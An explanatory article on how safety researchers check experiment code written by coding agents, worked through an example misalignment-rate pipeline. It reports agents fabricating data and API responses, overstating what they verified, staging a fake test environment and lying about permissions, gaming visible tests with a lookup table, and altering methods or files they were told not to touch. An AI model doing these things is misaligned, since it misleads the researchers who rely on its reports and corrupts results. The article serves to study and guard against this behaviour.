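# How Safety Researchers Check Research Code Written by AI Agents

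## What is checked, and how researchers check it now

Research code is software that scientists write to answer a question. It cleans data, runs a simulation, fits a statistical model or draws a figure for a paper, and much of it is run only a few times. In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, most research code runs experiments on models. It sends them prompts, collects and scores the replies, and turns the scores into a rate or a graph. If the code computes something other than what the researcher intended, the published result measures the wrong thing.

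Until recently, the researcher or a colleague wrote the code, but now a coding agent often does. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that writes, edits and runs code over many steps on a person's instruction. The researcher describes the experiment in ordinary language. The agent then opens the project's files, writes a script, runs it, and revises and reruns it when it gets errors, until it reports that the work is finished. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic says that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Deciding how to build a web page is largely an engineering matter, but in an experiment many of these decisions are scientific, such as whether an empty reply counts as a refusal or as missing data, which prompts to exclude from the analysis, and which formula to use for the error bar. The agent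 makes many such decisions that the instruction never mentioned, and the researcher may not learn that there was a choice.

Delegating code to agents also shifts researchers' time from writing to checking. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the astronomer Barnes (2026) estimates, from his own experience rather than measurement, that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is right. This difference explains why a researcher with a deadline reads only part of the code.

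### An experiment in eight steps

One example will serve throughout. A safety team has fine-tuned a model in two ways, which means that it continued the model's training on two different small datasets. The team wants to know which version more often gives misaligned answers, for instance answers that encourage harm or deceive the user. It asks a coding agent for a pipeline, a chain of steps that turns raw inputs into a reported number:

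1. Build a set of 200 prompts.
2. Sample one answer per prompt from each of the two fine-tuned models, 400 answers in all.
3. Build the judge prompt, the text that presents a question and its answer to a judge model (a language model that labels other models' outputs) and asks whether the answer is misaligned.
4. Call the judge model on every answer.
5. Parse the verdict, turning the judge's written reply into a label that the code can count.
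6. Filter and join the tables, removing unusable rows and matching the two answers to each prompt.
7. Compute the two misalignment rates and an interval for the difference between them.
8. Plot the result.

In step 7, each model's rate is its number of misaligned answers divided by *n*, the number of prompts. Because both models answer the same prompts, the interval should be based on the prompts where only one model's answer is misaligned. Let *b* be the number of prompts where only model A's answer is misaligned, and *c* the number where only model B's is. The difference in rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

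Suppose *b* is 20, *c* is 8, and both models go wrong on another 12 prompts. Model A's rate is then 16% and model B's is 10%, and the 95% interval for the six-point difference, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 0.9 to 11.1 points. Now suppose the agent used the textbook formula for two unrelated samples, which adds up *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for the two models before taking the square root. The interval becomes −0.6 to 12.6 points. Only the first interval excludes zero, so the choice of formula would change the result the team reports in its abstract. Both versions of the code run without errors and produce a plausible graph.

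### Why a clean run says so little

A run without errors shows that the computer could execute every instruction, but not that the instructions were the right ones. To check that, the researcher needs a way to tell what the correct output is, which software testers call a test oracle. Howden, in a 1981 survey quoted by DevelopSense, lists tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal design descriptions among the forms an oracle can take. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input. It notes that a human has to decide when no automatic oracle exists.

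Scientific programs are more prone than most to the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing what output is correct. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in their literature review *Testing Scientific Software*, give two causes. Scientists write some programs to find answers that nobody has yet, and other programs do calculations so complex that nobody can easily say what the output should be. Of the studies they reviewed, 30% reported oracle problems as a challenge. In place of a known correct output, scientists use a second program for the same task, a case with an exact mathematical solution, measurements, simplified data, or professional judgment.

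In the pipeline above, the team cannot look up whether the true rate for model A is 16% or 11%, because that is what the experiment is meant to find out. Several earlier steps do have an oracle. Anyone can count how many rows should remain after step 6, and a person who reads twenty of the judge's replies can see whether step 5 labeled each one correctly. The lack of an oracle mainly affects the final number, which goes into the paper and is also the output researchers look at most.

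Oracles can also mislead. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a text for software-testing teachers, describes misses, in which the checker believes that a faulty program passed, and false alarms, in which the checker believes that a sound program failed. Professional judgment can lead to both errors. For example, a rate of 16% looks fine to someone who expected 15%, even if the parsing step mislabeled a tenth of the replies.

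Users help catch faults in product software. When a shop's payment page breaks, orders stop, customers complain, and the company adds a test to catch that fault if it returns. Research code seldom has such users, since other people mostly see the graph. *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, a blog post about safety experiments, contrasts ordinary bugs, which cause crashes or broken features, with bugs in evaluation scripts, which can make a model appear aligned without giving any signal. Releasing the code only partly helps. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, an outsider can judge whether the method looks sensible but can't tell whether that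 code produced the published number.

Product developers also struggle to review agents' code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review the agent's code, 63% compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff (the list of lines that changed between two versions) and 38% rely on automated tests. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up, and about half find it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform. The most common check depends on written requirements, which a team exploring an open question often doesn't have.

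### What scientists say they do

The fullest account of how researchers check AI-written code comes from O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. In July and August 2025, they surveyed researchers who program. Those who used generative AI for programming described in their own words a specific, recent task, how they had used the tool, and how they had decided the output was acceptable. They then sorted 506 usable accounts by the kinds of checking each one mentioned. They labeled an account "test suite" only if it clearly described one, because most people who wrote "I tested it" meant that they had run the code.

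| Check that the researcher described | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Drew on domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
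| Asked a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |

About half the accounts (49.2%) mention a single check. The checks varied somewhat by task, and three of the tasks match the last three steps of the example pipeline. Running the code was the only check described in 26 of 121 accounts of preparing and merging data (step 6) and 7 of 55 accounts of statistical analysis (step 7). For plots (step 8), just over half the respondents looked at the picture, and some considered that enough. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be reasonable when the request was for thicker lines or new colors. They are less comfortable with judging data-handling code by its output, where a wrong merge may not show.

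The low figure for test suites is a lower bound, because respondents answered in free text and may have left out checks they made. Elsewhere in the survey, 28.7% of the same respondents said they regularly use unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. The low figure is also not directly comparable to the 38% for product developers, who chose from a list of options.

Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their evaluation of the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between that rating and which checks a person described, or how many (a correlation of .05). Confidence in the evaluation did correlate with confidence in the tool (.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (.30). Trust in the tool may partly replace checking it, or short written accounts may be too coarse to reveal a real link between confidence and checking.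 O'Brien and colleagues say they could not tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, a colleague's confidence that the code is right is a poor guide to how they checked it. Long-time programmers also described much the same checks as newer programmers.

It is unclear how far this applies to safety research. Of the respondents, 97.6% worked in the United States and 93.7% at universities, and fewer than a tenth were in computer and information sciences. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7%, and only seven people (1.4%) named Claude Code. So most were asking a chatbot for a piece of code and pasting it in, which meant they handled each piece themselves. Researchers no longer do that when an agent writes and runs a whole pipeline. Safety researchers probably program more than the average respondent, which might raise the share who write tests, but the flat result for experience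 is a reason not to count on it.

No published survey seems to cover how safety researchers check code written by agents. The closest recent one is Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists. One in five used a coding agent more than once a week, and nearly all of those had AI write analysis code. Anthropic published no figures on how they check that code.

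### Eight projects with agents

The closest evidence on work with actual agents is a field report that OpenAI released in July 2026, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues. It collects eight case studies from groups that used agents on scientific software, mostly in computational biology. The projects ranged from repairing an old library's build process to rewriting a program of more than 20,000 lines in another language.

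The report has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI sells a coding agent, and an OpenAI employee contributed to three of the eight cases. The projects were not a random sample, and a failed project had little chance of being included. The groups wrote up their own projects after finishing them, with no common protocol. The editors checked the write-ups for internal consistency and looked at some public files, but did not reproduce every benchmark or validate every result.

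The contributors' accounts of their own work are still informative, partly because they don't make the product look better. In seven of the eight projects, people put their effort into verification by defining what would count as success, choosing the test data and tracking down discrepancies. Li and colleagues add that the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that a task was complete, and they call compilation and plausible-looking output "very weak evidence of correctness." In the eighth project, HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing reads, the agent built the checks itself and the person did essentially nothing after the first prompt. The task was to make an existing program faster without changing a single byte of its output, so the old program could supply the correct output for any input.

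Most of the eight cases had an older implementation or a known answer to compare against. A safety experiment on two new models has neither, so it is closer to the hardest cases in the collection. When one group went beyond copying an existing statistics package and had the agent add new methods, the first results looked plausible but were defective, and only further diagnostics exposed the faults. The checks could also fail. In HelixForge, a tool that inserts known mutations into sequencing data, a faulty audit raised a false alarm, and the agent responded by changing the main program.

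### The order of the checks

In the university accounts, researchers usually run the code, look at the output, and then read the code, if they read it at all. This rests on individual descriptions, because O'Brien and colleagues counted checks but not the order in which people did them. One respondent first checked whether the script ran, then searched the output for wrong or missing values. Another read the code only once it seemed to work, and said, "I guess I am frequently running untested code." A third said they read less as a project grew longer and more complicated. Some read the code first, and a few always retype generated code instead of pasting it.

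The order matters because the result of each check determines whether the next one happens. A researcher who opens the code only when the graph looks odd will mostly check the code behind surprising results. Suppose the team in the example pipeline expects model A to be worse. A parsing fault that raises A's rate will go unnoticed, but one that lowers it will lead someone to read the parser. The remaining errors will then tend to support the hypothesis, even though nobody intended it.

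In the OpenAI report, researchers more often started with the output. Where they could not expect it to be identical, they set tolerances or other acceptance criteria before evaluating anything. The agent then worked toward those criteria in stages, first on small synthetic inputs, which run quickly, and later on real data, which repeatedly exposed cases the synthetic inputs lacked. Close reading came last and was aimed at specific discrepancies. The group that rewrote STAR, a widely used program for matching RNA sequences to a genome, got past 90% agreement with the original only by following individual sequences through both programs to find where the results diverged.

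## Errors that leave a plausible result

A researcher who runs the code and looks at the graph will catch errors that stop the program or make the graph look wrong, but will miss silent errors, which raise no error message and leave a plausible result. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of agents on astrophysics tasks, found that an agent working without added context failed mainly through silent errors, and that it never volunteered a known problem in its own output. No comparable study of safety experiments seems to exist.

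Silent errors arise in several ways, and each shows differently. The table gives an example of each for the example pipeline.

| Error | How it arises | What the team might see |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback | The code meets an unexpected input and carries on with a default value | Misalignment rates that are too low, with no rows missing |
| Invented or substituted data | The agent can't get the real input and makes a stand-in | Verdicts in the right format, though nothing ever called the judge model |
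| Bug read as a breakthrough | The agent takes a faulty result at face value | A rate of exactly 0% for model B, and a paragraph explaining why |
| Weak result described as strong | The agent's summary goes further than the numbers | "Model A is clearly worse," above an interval that includes zero |
| Unrequested change of method | The agent meets an obstacle and alters the design | The expected graph, but from 50 prompts instead of 200 |
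| Report that overstates the work | The agent describes steps or checks it never carried out | "All verdicts validated," with no validation in the log |

Several of these errors can occur together. For example, an agent that invents data to get past an obstacle may also omit this from its summary.

### Silent fallbacks and defaults

A fallback is code that takes over when something goes wrong, for example by using a default value or skipping a row. A silent fallback leaves no record. Fallbacks are often sensible in product software, since a web server should stay up when it gets bad input. But the computational biologist Matsen wants a scientific pipeline to halt at the first sign that the inputs differ from his expectations, as he writes in *Writing scientific code using agents*, a post from Fred Hutch, the cancer research center where he works.

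Matsen attributes the agents' habit to their training. Claude learned to be helpful to programmers on average, and in most settings "good" code handles odd cases without stopping, so the agent writes code that fills in defaults and suppresses errors. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives a similar but broader explanation. There is far more training data for building software than for running experiments, more customers want software, and the benchmarks that developers compete on mostly measure software tasks. Both explanations come from people who use agents daily, and neither is based on measurements.

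Agents also leave out checks they should write. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tambon and colleagues, who found that 35% of the model-written code they examined was less robust than human code. Missing conditional checks caused over 90% of the weaknesses. Like a silent default, a missing check can let a bad input pass into the results unnoticed.

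The parsing in step 5 of the example pipeline is an easy place for such a fault. Suppose the judge prompt asks for a reply in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a field named "misaligned" that is either true or false. An agent might write this parser:

```python
def parse_verdict(reply):
    try:
        return json.loads(reply)["misaligned"]
    except Exception:
        return False
```

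The function returns the judge's verdict if it can read the reply. Otherwise, the last two lines return False, which the rest of the pipeline counts as "not misaligned." This can happen when the judge puts a sentence before the JSON, hits its length limit halfway through, or declines to discuss a harmful answer.

Suppose a working parser would count 32 misaligned answers from model A and 20 from model B on the 200 prompts, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose also that the judge's reply is unreadable for ten of A's misaligned answers and two of B's. Eight of A's ten are on prompts where only A's answer was misaligned, and both of B's are on prompts where only B's was. A's measured rate drops from 16% to 11%, and B's drops from 10% to 9%. The six-point difference shrinks to two points, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 6.4, and the team reports no clear difference between the models.

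The graph has two ordinary bars, both tables have 200 rows, and the log contains no errors. The only odd sign is that all 400 free-text replies from a language model produced clean verdicts. The bug can only lower the measured misalignment rates, so the models look safer than they are. It probably affects the worst answers most, because a judge is most likely to refuse or write at length when grading them. Planting a known number of misaligned answers would expose the bug, because the pipeline would find fewer than the team had planted.

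Matsen's remedy is a rule in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads: "Code must fail immediately when expected conditions aren't met." His example is a program that can't find the model it needs. It should stop and name the missing model instead of loading the first one available. In the example pipeline, that fallback could load model A twice, and the team would then find no difference between A and itself. With the rule, the parser becomes:

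```python
def parse_verdict(reply):
    verdict = json.loads(reply)["misaligned"]
    if not isinstance(verdict, bool):
        raise ValueError(f"Unreadable verdict: {reply!r}")
    return verdict
```

A malformed reply now stops the program. The added check also catches a judge that returns "false" as text, which Python treats as true in a yes-or-no test.

Stopping at every malformed reply is impractical when the inputs come from a language model, because almost any large run will contain some. Step 4 should therefore save every raw reply before step 5 reads it, so that a crash doesn't waste the calls. A team may also prefer to add a third label, "unreadable," report its count next to the final rates, and stop the program only when the count passes a set limit. Dropping the unreadable rows doesn't correct the result. In the example, A's rate would be 22 out of 190, or 11.6%, still far below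 16%. Until someone reads the twelve unreadable replies, the team can only say that A's rate is between 11% and 16% and B's is between 9% and 10%.

Agents don't always follow standing instructions. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an account of work on a scientific program called TMAP8, reports that a file of coding standards and testing requirements made plausible but wrong output less frequent, but the agent still occasionally produced it where the instructions were too vague.

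The programmer Kuvshynov found a real bug of the same kind as the unreadable verdict and described it in *Using Claude Code, May 2026*. Claude Code had to write a scorer for validators, programs that judge whether a file in a format such as JSON is valid. At first the scorer used only the validator's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, and treated anything other than zero as "invalid." A validator that crashed or ran out of time therefore got credit for a correct answer whenever the test file really was invalid.

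Kuvshynov then asked for a scorer that used a printed verdict instead. Claude Code made the change but ignored the exit code, so a validator could print an answer, crash, and still pass. Kuvshynov thinks a good engineer should catch this. Both versions treated a program that failed as if it had given a normal answer.

### Invented and substituted data

The parser invents data one row at a time, but an agent can also invent a whole dataset. Goodfire lists this under "shortcutting," the first of three patterns it sees in research agents. An agent that can't fix a bug generates synthetic data so it can still deliver a final figure. In Goodfire's example, the agent couldn't download the dataset it was told to use, so it reasoned that it would draw the trend it expected.

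*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes the same sequence in several tasks. The agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into errors, poor convergence or slow performance. It then fills the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of looking for the cause. The files have the required format, but in several key figures the data were off by orders of magnitude.

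*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests how AI agents act when they can't complete a task honestly. In three scenarios the source file was empty (one had nine column headings and no rows), and every model tested generated synthetic data and delivered a substantive report. In seven other scenarios the agent had to call an outside service it couldn't reach, and six of seven models substituted a mock call. One Qwen model had no access key for Anthropic's service, so it fabricated a complete response with a message number and usage statistics. It then wrote an analysis of that response without disclosing any of this. The benchmark's designers chose situations in which the agent was stuck, so the results don't measure how often agents invent data in ordinary work.

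Safety experiments depend on paid services, access keys and restricted models, any of which can be unavailable when an agent needs them. If the key for the judge model has expired, an agent could write a stand-in judge to test the later steps and then leave it in place. The verdicts would have the right format and the graph would look normal, but the provider's usage record, which is separate from the pipeline's results, would show no calls to the judge model.

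### Misread results

Sometimes the agent misreads real data. Goodfire calls one version of this "eureka"-ing, where the agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough, for instance by accepting 100% accuracy caused by a coding error. In the example pipeline, a sampling fault might make model B return empty answers. The judge would score these as harmless, model B's rate would come out at 0%, and the agent would report that the second fine-tuning dataset removes misalignment.

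In a case from Kuvshynov's note, two validators scored −1 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is right, about 0 for guesswork and −1 when every answer is wrong. The programs were timing out and the scorer marked each timeout as a wrong answer, but Claude Code said that someone must have swapped the labels, which would also produce that score. Kuvshynov found the cause by inspecting the runs and asking the agent to reproduce the problem, and notes that the agent doesn't do this on its own.

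Goodfire calls its remaining pattern "p-hacking," meaning putting a misleading positive spin on negative results. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal." The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and flipping a coin gives about 0.5 if half the cases are positive. Another agent's write-up emphasized the one input out of 100 that showed a positive result. The numbers behind such a summary can be correct, so a test of the code would pass.

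Goodfire attributes all three patterns to what is in effect the oracle problem, because an agent running an experiment has no test suite to show when the work is complete or whether the result is right. Goodfire finds that agents lean toward optimism in that situation. It uses critic agents to counter this and expects many of the behaviors to disappear as models improve. The models named in its post, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, so newer agents may already do better.

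### Unrequested changes of method

An unrequested change replaces something the researcher specified, so it goes further than filling a gap in the instruction. *PRBench* links such changes to long sessions, in which an agent writing, debugging and rerunning code may drift from its earlier instructions toward shortcuts that meet the format requirements without doing the intended computation. *SciIntegrity-Bench* describes agents that correctly note a flaw in the method, often in a code comment, and then use the method anyway because it is easier to carry out.

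Some of these changes are easy to notice. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalog of coding-agent failures, lists an agent that was explicitly told not to modify any existing code. It changed core configuration files anyway, and the system no longer started.

A change to an experiment seldom causes a crash. Suppose the judge model's provider limits the number of calls, and the agent cuts the prompts from 200 to 50 to finish in time. If the proportions stay the same, model A gives 8 misaligned answers and model B gives 5, so the graph still shows 16% and 10%. But if A alone gives a misaligned answer on five prompts and B alone on two, the confidence interval for the difference is about −4.2 to 16.2 points instead of 0.9 to 11.1. Without error bars, the graph would look the same as the one the team asked for.

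*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* reports that Luo and colleagues (2025) evaluated two open-source systems that carry out and write up whole studies. They found that the systems chose favorable benchmarks, let training and evaluation data overlap, misused metrics, and selected results after the fact. A reader of the final paper could easily overlook all four problems, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them.

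### Reports that overstate the work

The agent's closing message is often the first thing a researcher reads. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) measured how often agents oversell their work in real sessions. Transluce counts a session if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more verified than the transcript supports, whether or not the agent intended this. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran has oversold, even if the tests would have passed. The session still counts if the agent later corrects the claim, and a warning helps only if it names the specific gap.

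| Sessions | Number | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own coding sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Language models produced these labels, with some human checking. Claude Fable expanded a short description and some annotated transcripts into a detailed rubric, which staff revised by hand. Claude Opus 5 then judged the sessions using the rubric. While refining the rubric, staff ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read the cases it flagged as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labeled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the severe verdicts, and staff reviewed the disagreements.

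Most of this checking went to the severe cases, so the 34.7% is less certain than the 1.8%. The larger figure also includes minor overstatements. In one, the agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working," although it couldn't log in to see the page. In a severe case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received sixteen empty replies, and recorded a specific decision by the user each time.

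The rates for the two groups of sessions differ by a factor of six. Users, tasks and models all varied, so neither number gives a general rate for coding agents. The numbers also don't measure how often the code was wrong. The rates may be higher for safety research, since its results are harder to check. Transluce drew on Greenblatt's account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt often gives agents hard tasks that are difficult to check and lets them run alone for a long time. He expects this to make such behavior both more common and more visible, and notes that his use is not typical.

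METR, an organization that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, found in its Frontier Risk Report that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. It identified these by reviewing runs that had been counted as successes. Cheating was much more common on the hardest tasks. The tasks came from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 benchmark suite, and had a defined success criterion, which an exploratory experiment lacks.

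How an evaluator treats such runs can greatly change the result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that in a separate METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated task length ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR handled the cheating attempts. METR considers none of these values reliable. Intent is secondary for a researcher who wants to know whether a number is right, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The institute says it reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations.

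Asking the agent for proof doesn't always help. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video made in the project's normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from a browser-automation tool instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.

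Luu found the video convincing, but something about it felt wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand in the real environment. In doing so, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. This is one anecdote about a model that is more than a year old, but it still matters for checking because the agent produced both the test and the video that were supposed to support its claim.

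### Working code and a poor experiment

Some plausible results are wrong or empty even though the code works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

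The agents did all the engineering, including debugging GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected to the agents' judgment. In the personas paper, the agent hand-picked the traits it studied and gave little reason for the size or coverage of its training data. In the other study, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap." A second run on that question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had much the same weaknesses, though it used a real dataset. In the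 example pipeline, every function could be correct and the agent could still make a similar error by writing a small set of prompts itself, finding a small difference between the models, and concluding that fine-tuning has no effect.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved to the project. They found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better, although seven of the eleven collaborators had expected selective reporting. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. That differs from Goodfire's experience, perhaps because the models were newer or because the setup included repeated reviews. The study covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so the reason for the difference can't be determined from it.

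A conference review is a weak test of code, since NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of the work) invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had explicit instructions to double-check their work, caught each problem before the final draft. In the tabular-data study, a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

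## Tests and invariants the agent did not write

Software teams guard against silent errors with automated tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and fail if the output differs from an expected value. Coding agents write tests quickly, so a pipeline may come with many passing tests. These can warn the team when a later edit breaks something, but they are much weaker evidence that the code was right to begin with, because the agent may have taken the expected values from its own understanding of the task.

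### Why an agent's own tests share its mistakes

Take the faulty parser from the example pipeline, which returned False, meaning "not misaligned," whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply. An agent that wrote it on the assumption that this was sensible could add the following test:

```python
def test_malformed_reply():
    assert parse_verdict("I can't assess this answer.") is False
```

A test that checks for a parser's buggy output will pass, and in a list of tests it looks like evidence of care. It also protects the bug, since fixing the parser makes the test fail.

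The field report by Li and colleagues describes how James Ferguson, a genomics researcher, used Claude Code to write svb, a library that compresses raw readings from a type of DNA sequencer. The agent repeatedly tried to replace the specified methods with simplified, incorrect ones. It also wrote tests that passed and looked plausible but were invalid. Ferguson caught the substitutions by reading the code at each iteration, not through the tests.

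An easy but weak test for a compression library is to compress some numbers, decompress them and check that the same numbers come back. The test can pass even when the code is wrong, because a mistake in the compression can cancel a matching mistake in the decompression. Ferguson's project also had automatic tests that avoid this problem by passing data back and forth between svb and an established library for the same format, whose developers had not worked from the agent's assumptions.

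Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much faulty code affects the tests written after it. They had five language models write solutions to short programming tasks and kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They dropped the most obvious faults, which made more than half of the reference tests fail. Tests that the models generated before any code existed exposed 25% of the remaining faults, while tests generated after the faulty code exposed about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. They suggest that because a language model generates text based on what came before, an error in the code influences the tests it writes next.

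The models were mostly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the tasks were far shorter than a research pipeline, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Even when the model could not see the faulty code, its tests caught only 25% of the faults, and a model that misreads a task once may well misread it again.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models given buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84% of all tests) than tests that exposed it (2.98%). The other 93% did neither, so a long list of passing tests may have nothing to do with the bug.

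### What independence requires

Tests are independent of the code when their expected values come from the specification, the researcher's own statement of what the experiment should do. For step 5, this can be a short table:

| The judge's reply | Label the researcher wants |
|---|---|
| `{"misaligned": true}` | misaligned |
| `{"misaligned": false}` | not misaligned |
| `{"misaligned": "false"}`, with the answer as text | unreadable |
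| `Here is my verdict: {"misaligned": true}` | misaligned |
| `{"misal`, cut off by the length limit | unreadable |
| An empty reply | unreadable |

Writing the table takes a few minutes and makes the researcher settle questions that the agent would otherwise settle alone. For instance, another researcher might count the fourth reply as unreadable, because a judge that ignores the format may have ignored other instructions too.

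Researchers should write a test's expected values before the code exists, because afterward it is tempting to run the code and copy its output into the test. They can also run the test before the function is written to confirm that it fails, since a test that passes without the function isn't testing it.

An agent can still write the tests if one session writes them from the specification and a separate session, with no permission to edit them, writes the code. The agent writing the tests then doesn't see the faulty code, though both sessions may still misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Barnes adds that, where possible, tests should be scripts that give the same answer every time, not prompts asking an AI agent whether the output looks right.

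Some tests should also be hidden from the agent. An agent that can run a test will usually revise the code until the test passes, and it may do this by writing code that handles only the tested input. These held-out tests can show whether the code works beyond the visible examples. The researcher keeps them outside the folders the agent can read and runs them by hand. Once the researcher pastes a failing input into the conversation, that test is no longer held out, and the next round needs a new one.

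### How far visible tests can mislead

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between an agent's results on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 programming tasks range from a program that reads JSON files, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may do both in one query.

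The held-out tests check only what the specification requires, and the reference solution passes both the visible and held-out tests. The benchmark measures the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. This gap should be zero for a program that meets the specification.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model, but did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't reliably predict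 the gap for a single project.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The term covers different kinds of behavior. Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The automated search that managed the agent had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but it kept the lookup table because the visible score was higher. A researcher who keeps whichever version passes the most visible tests would make the same choice.

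Far more often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately and failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added. The example pipeline could fail in the same way. Suppose step 5 correctly labels a bad reply "unreadable," and step 7 counts a reply as misaligned if Python treats its label as true. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so step 7 would count every unreadable reply as misaligned. Separate tests of steps 5 and 7 would pass, but a held-out test that runs steps 5 to 7 on six written replies, one of them unreadable, would catch the fault.

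Showing the agent more tests is not a reliable substitute. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased the gap for the C compiler by 25.

Human supervision didn't remove the gap between visible and held-out test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous supervision, and it passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. In a safety experiment, the equivalent inputs are empty answers, refusals and malformed verdicts.

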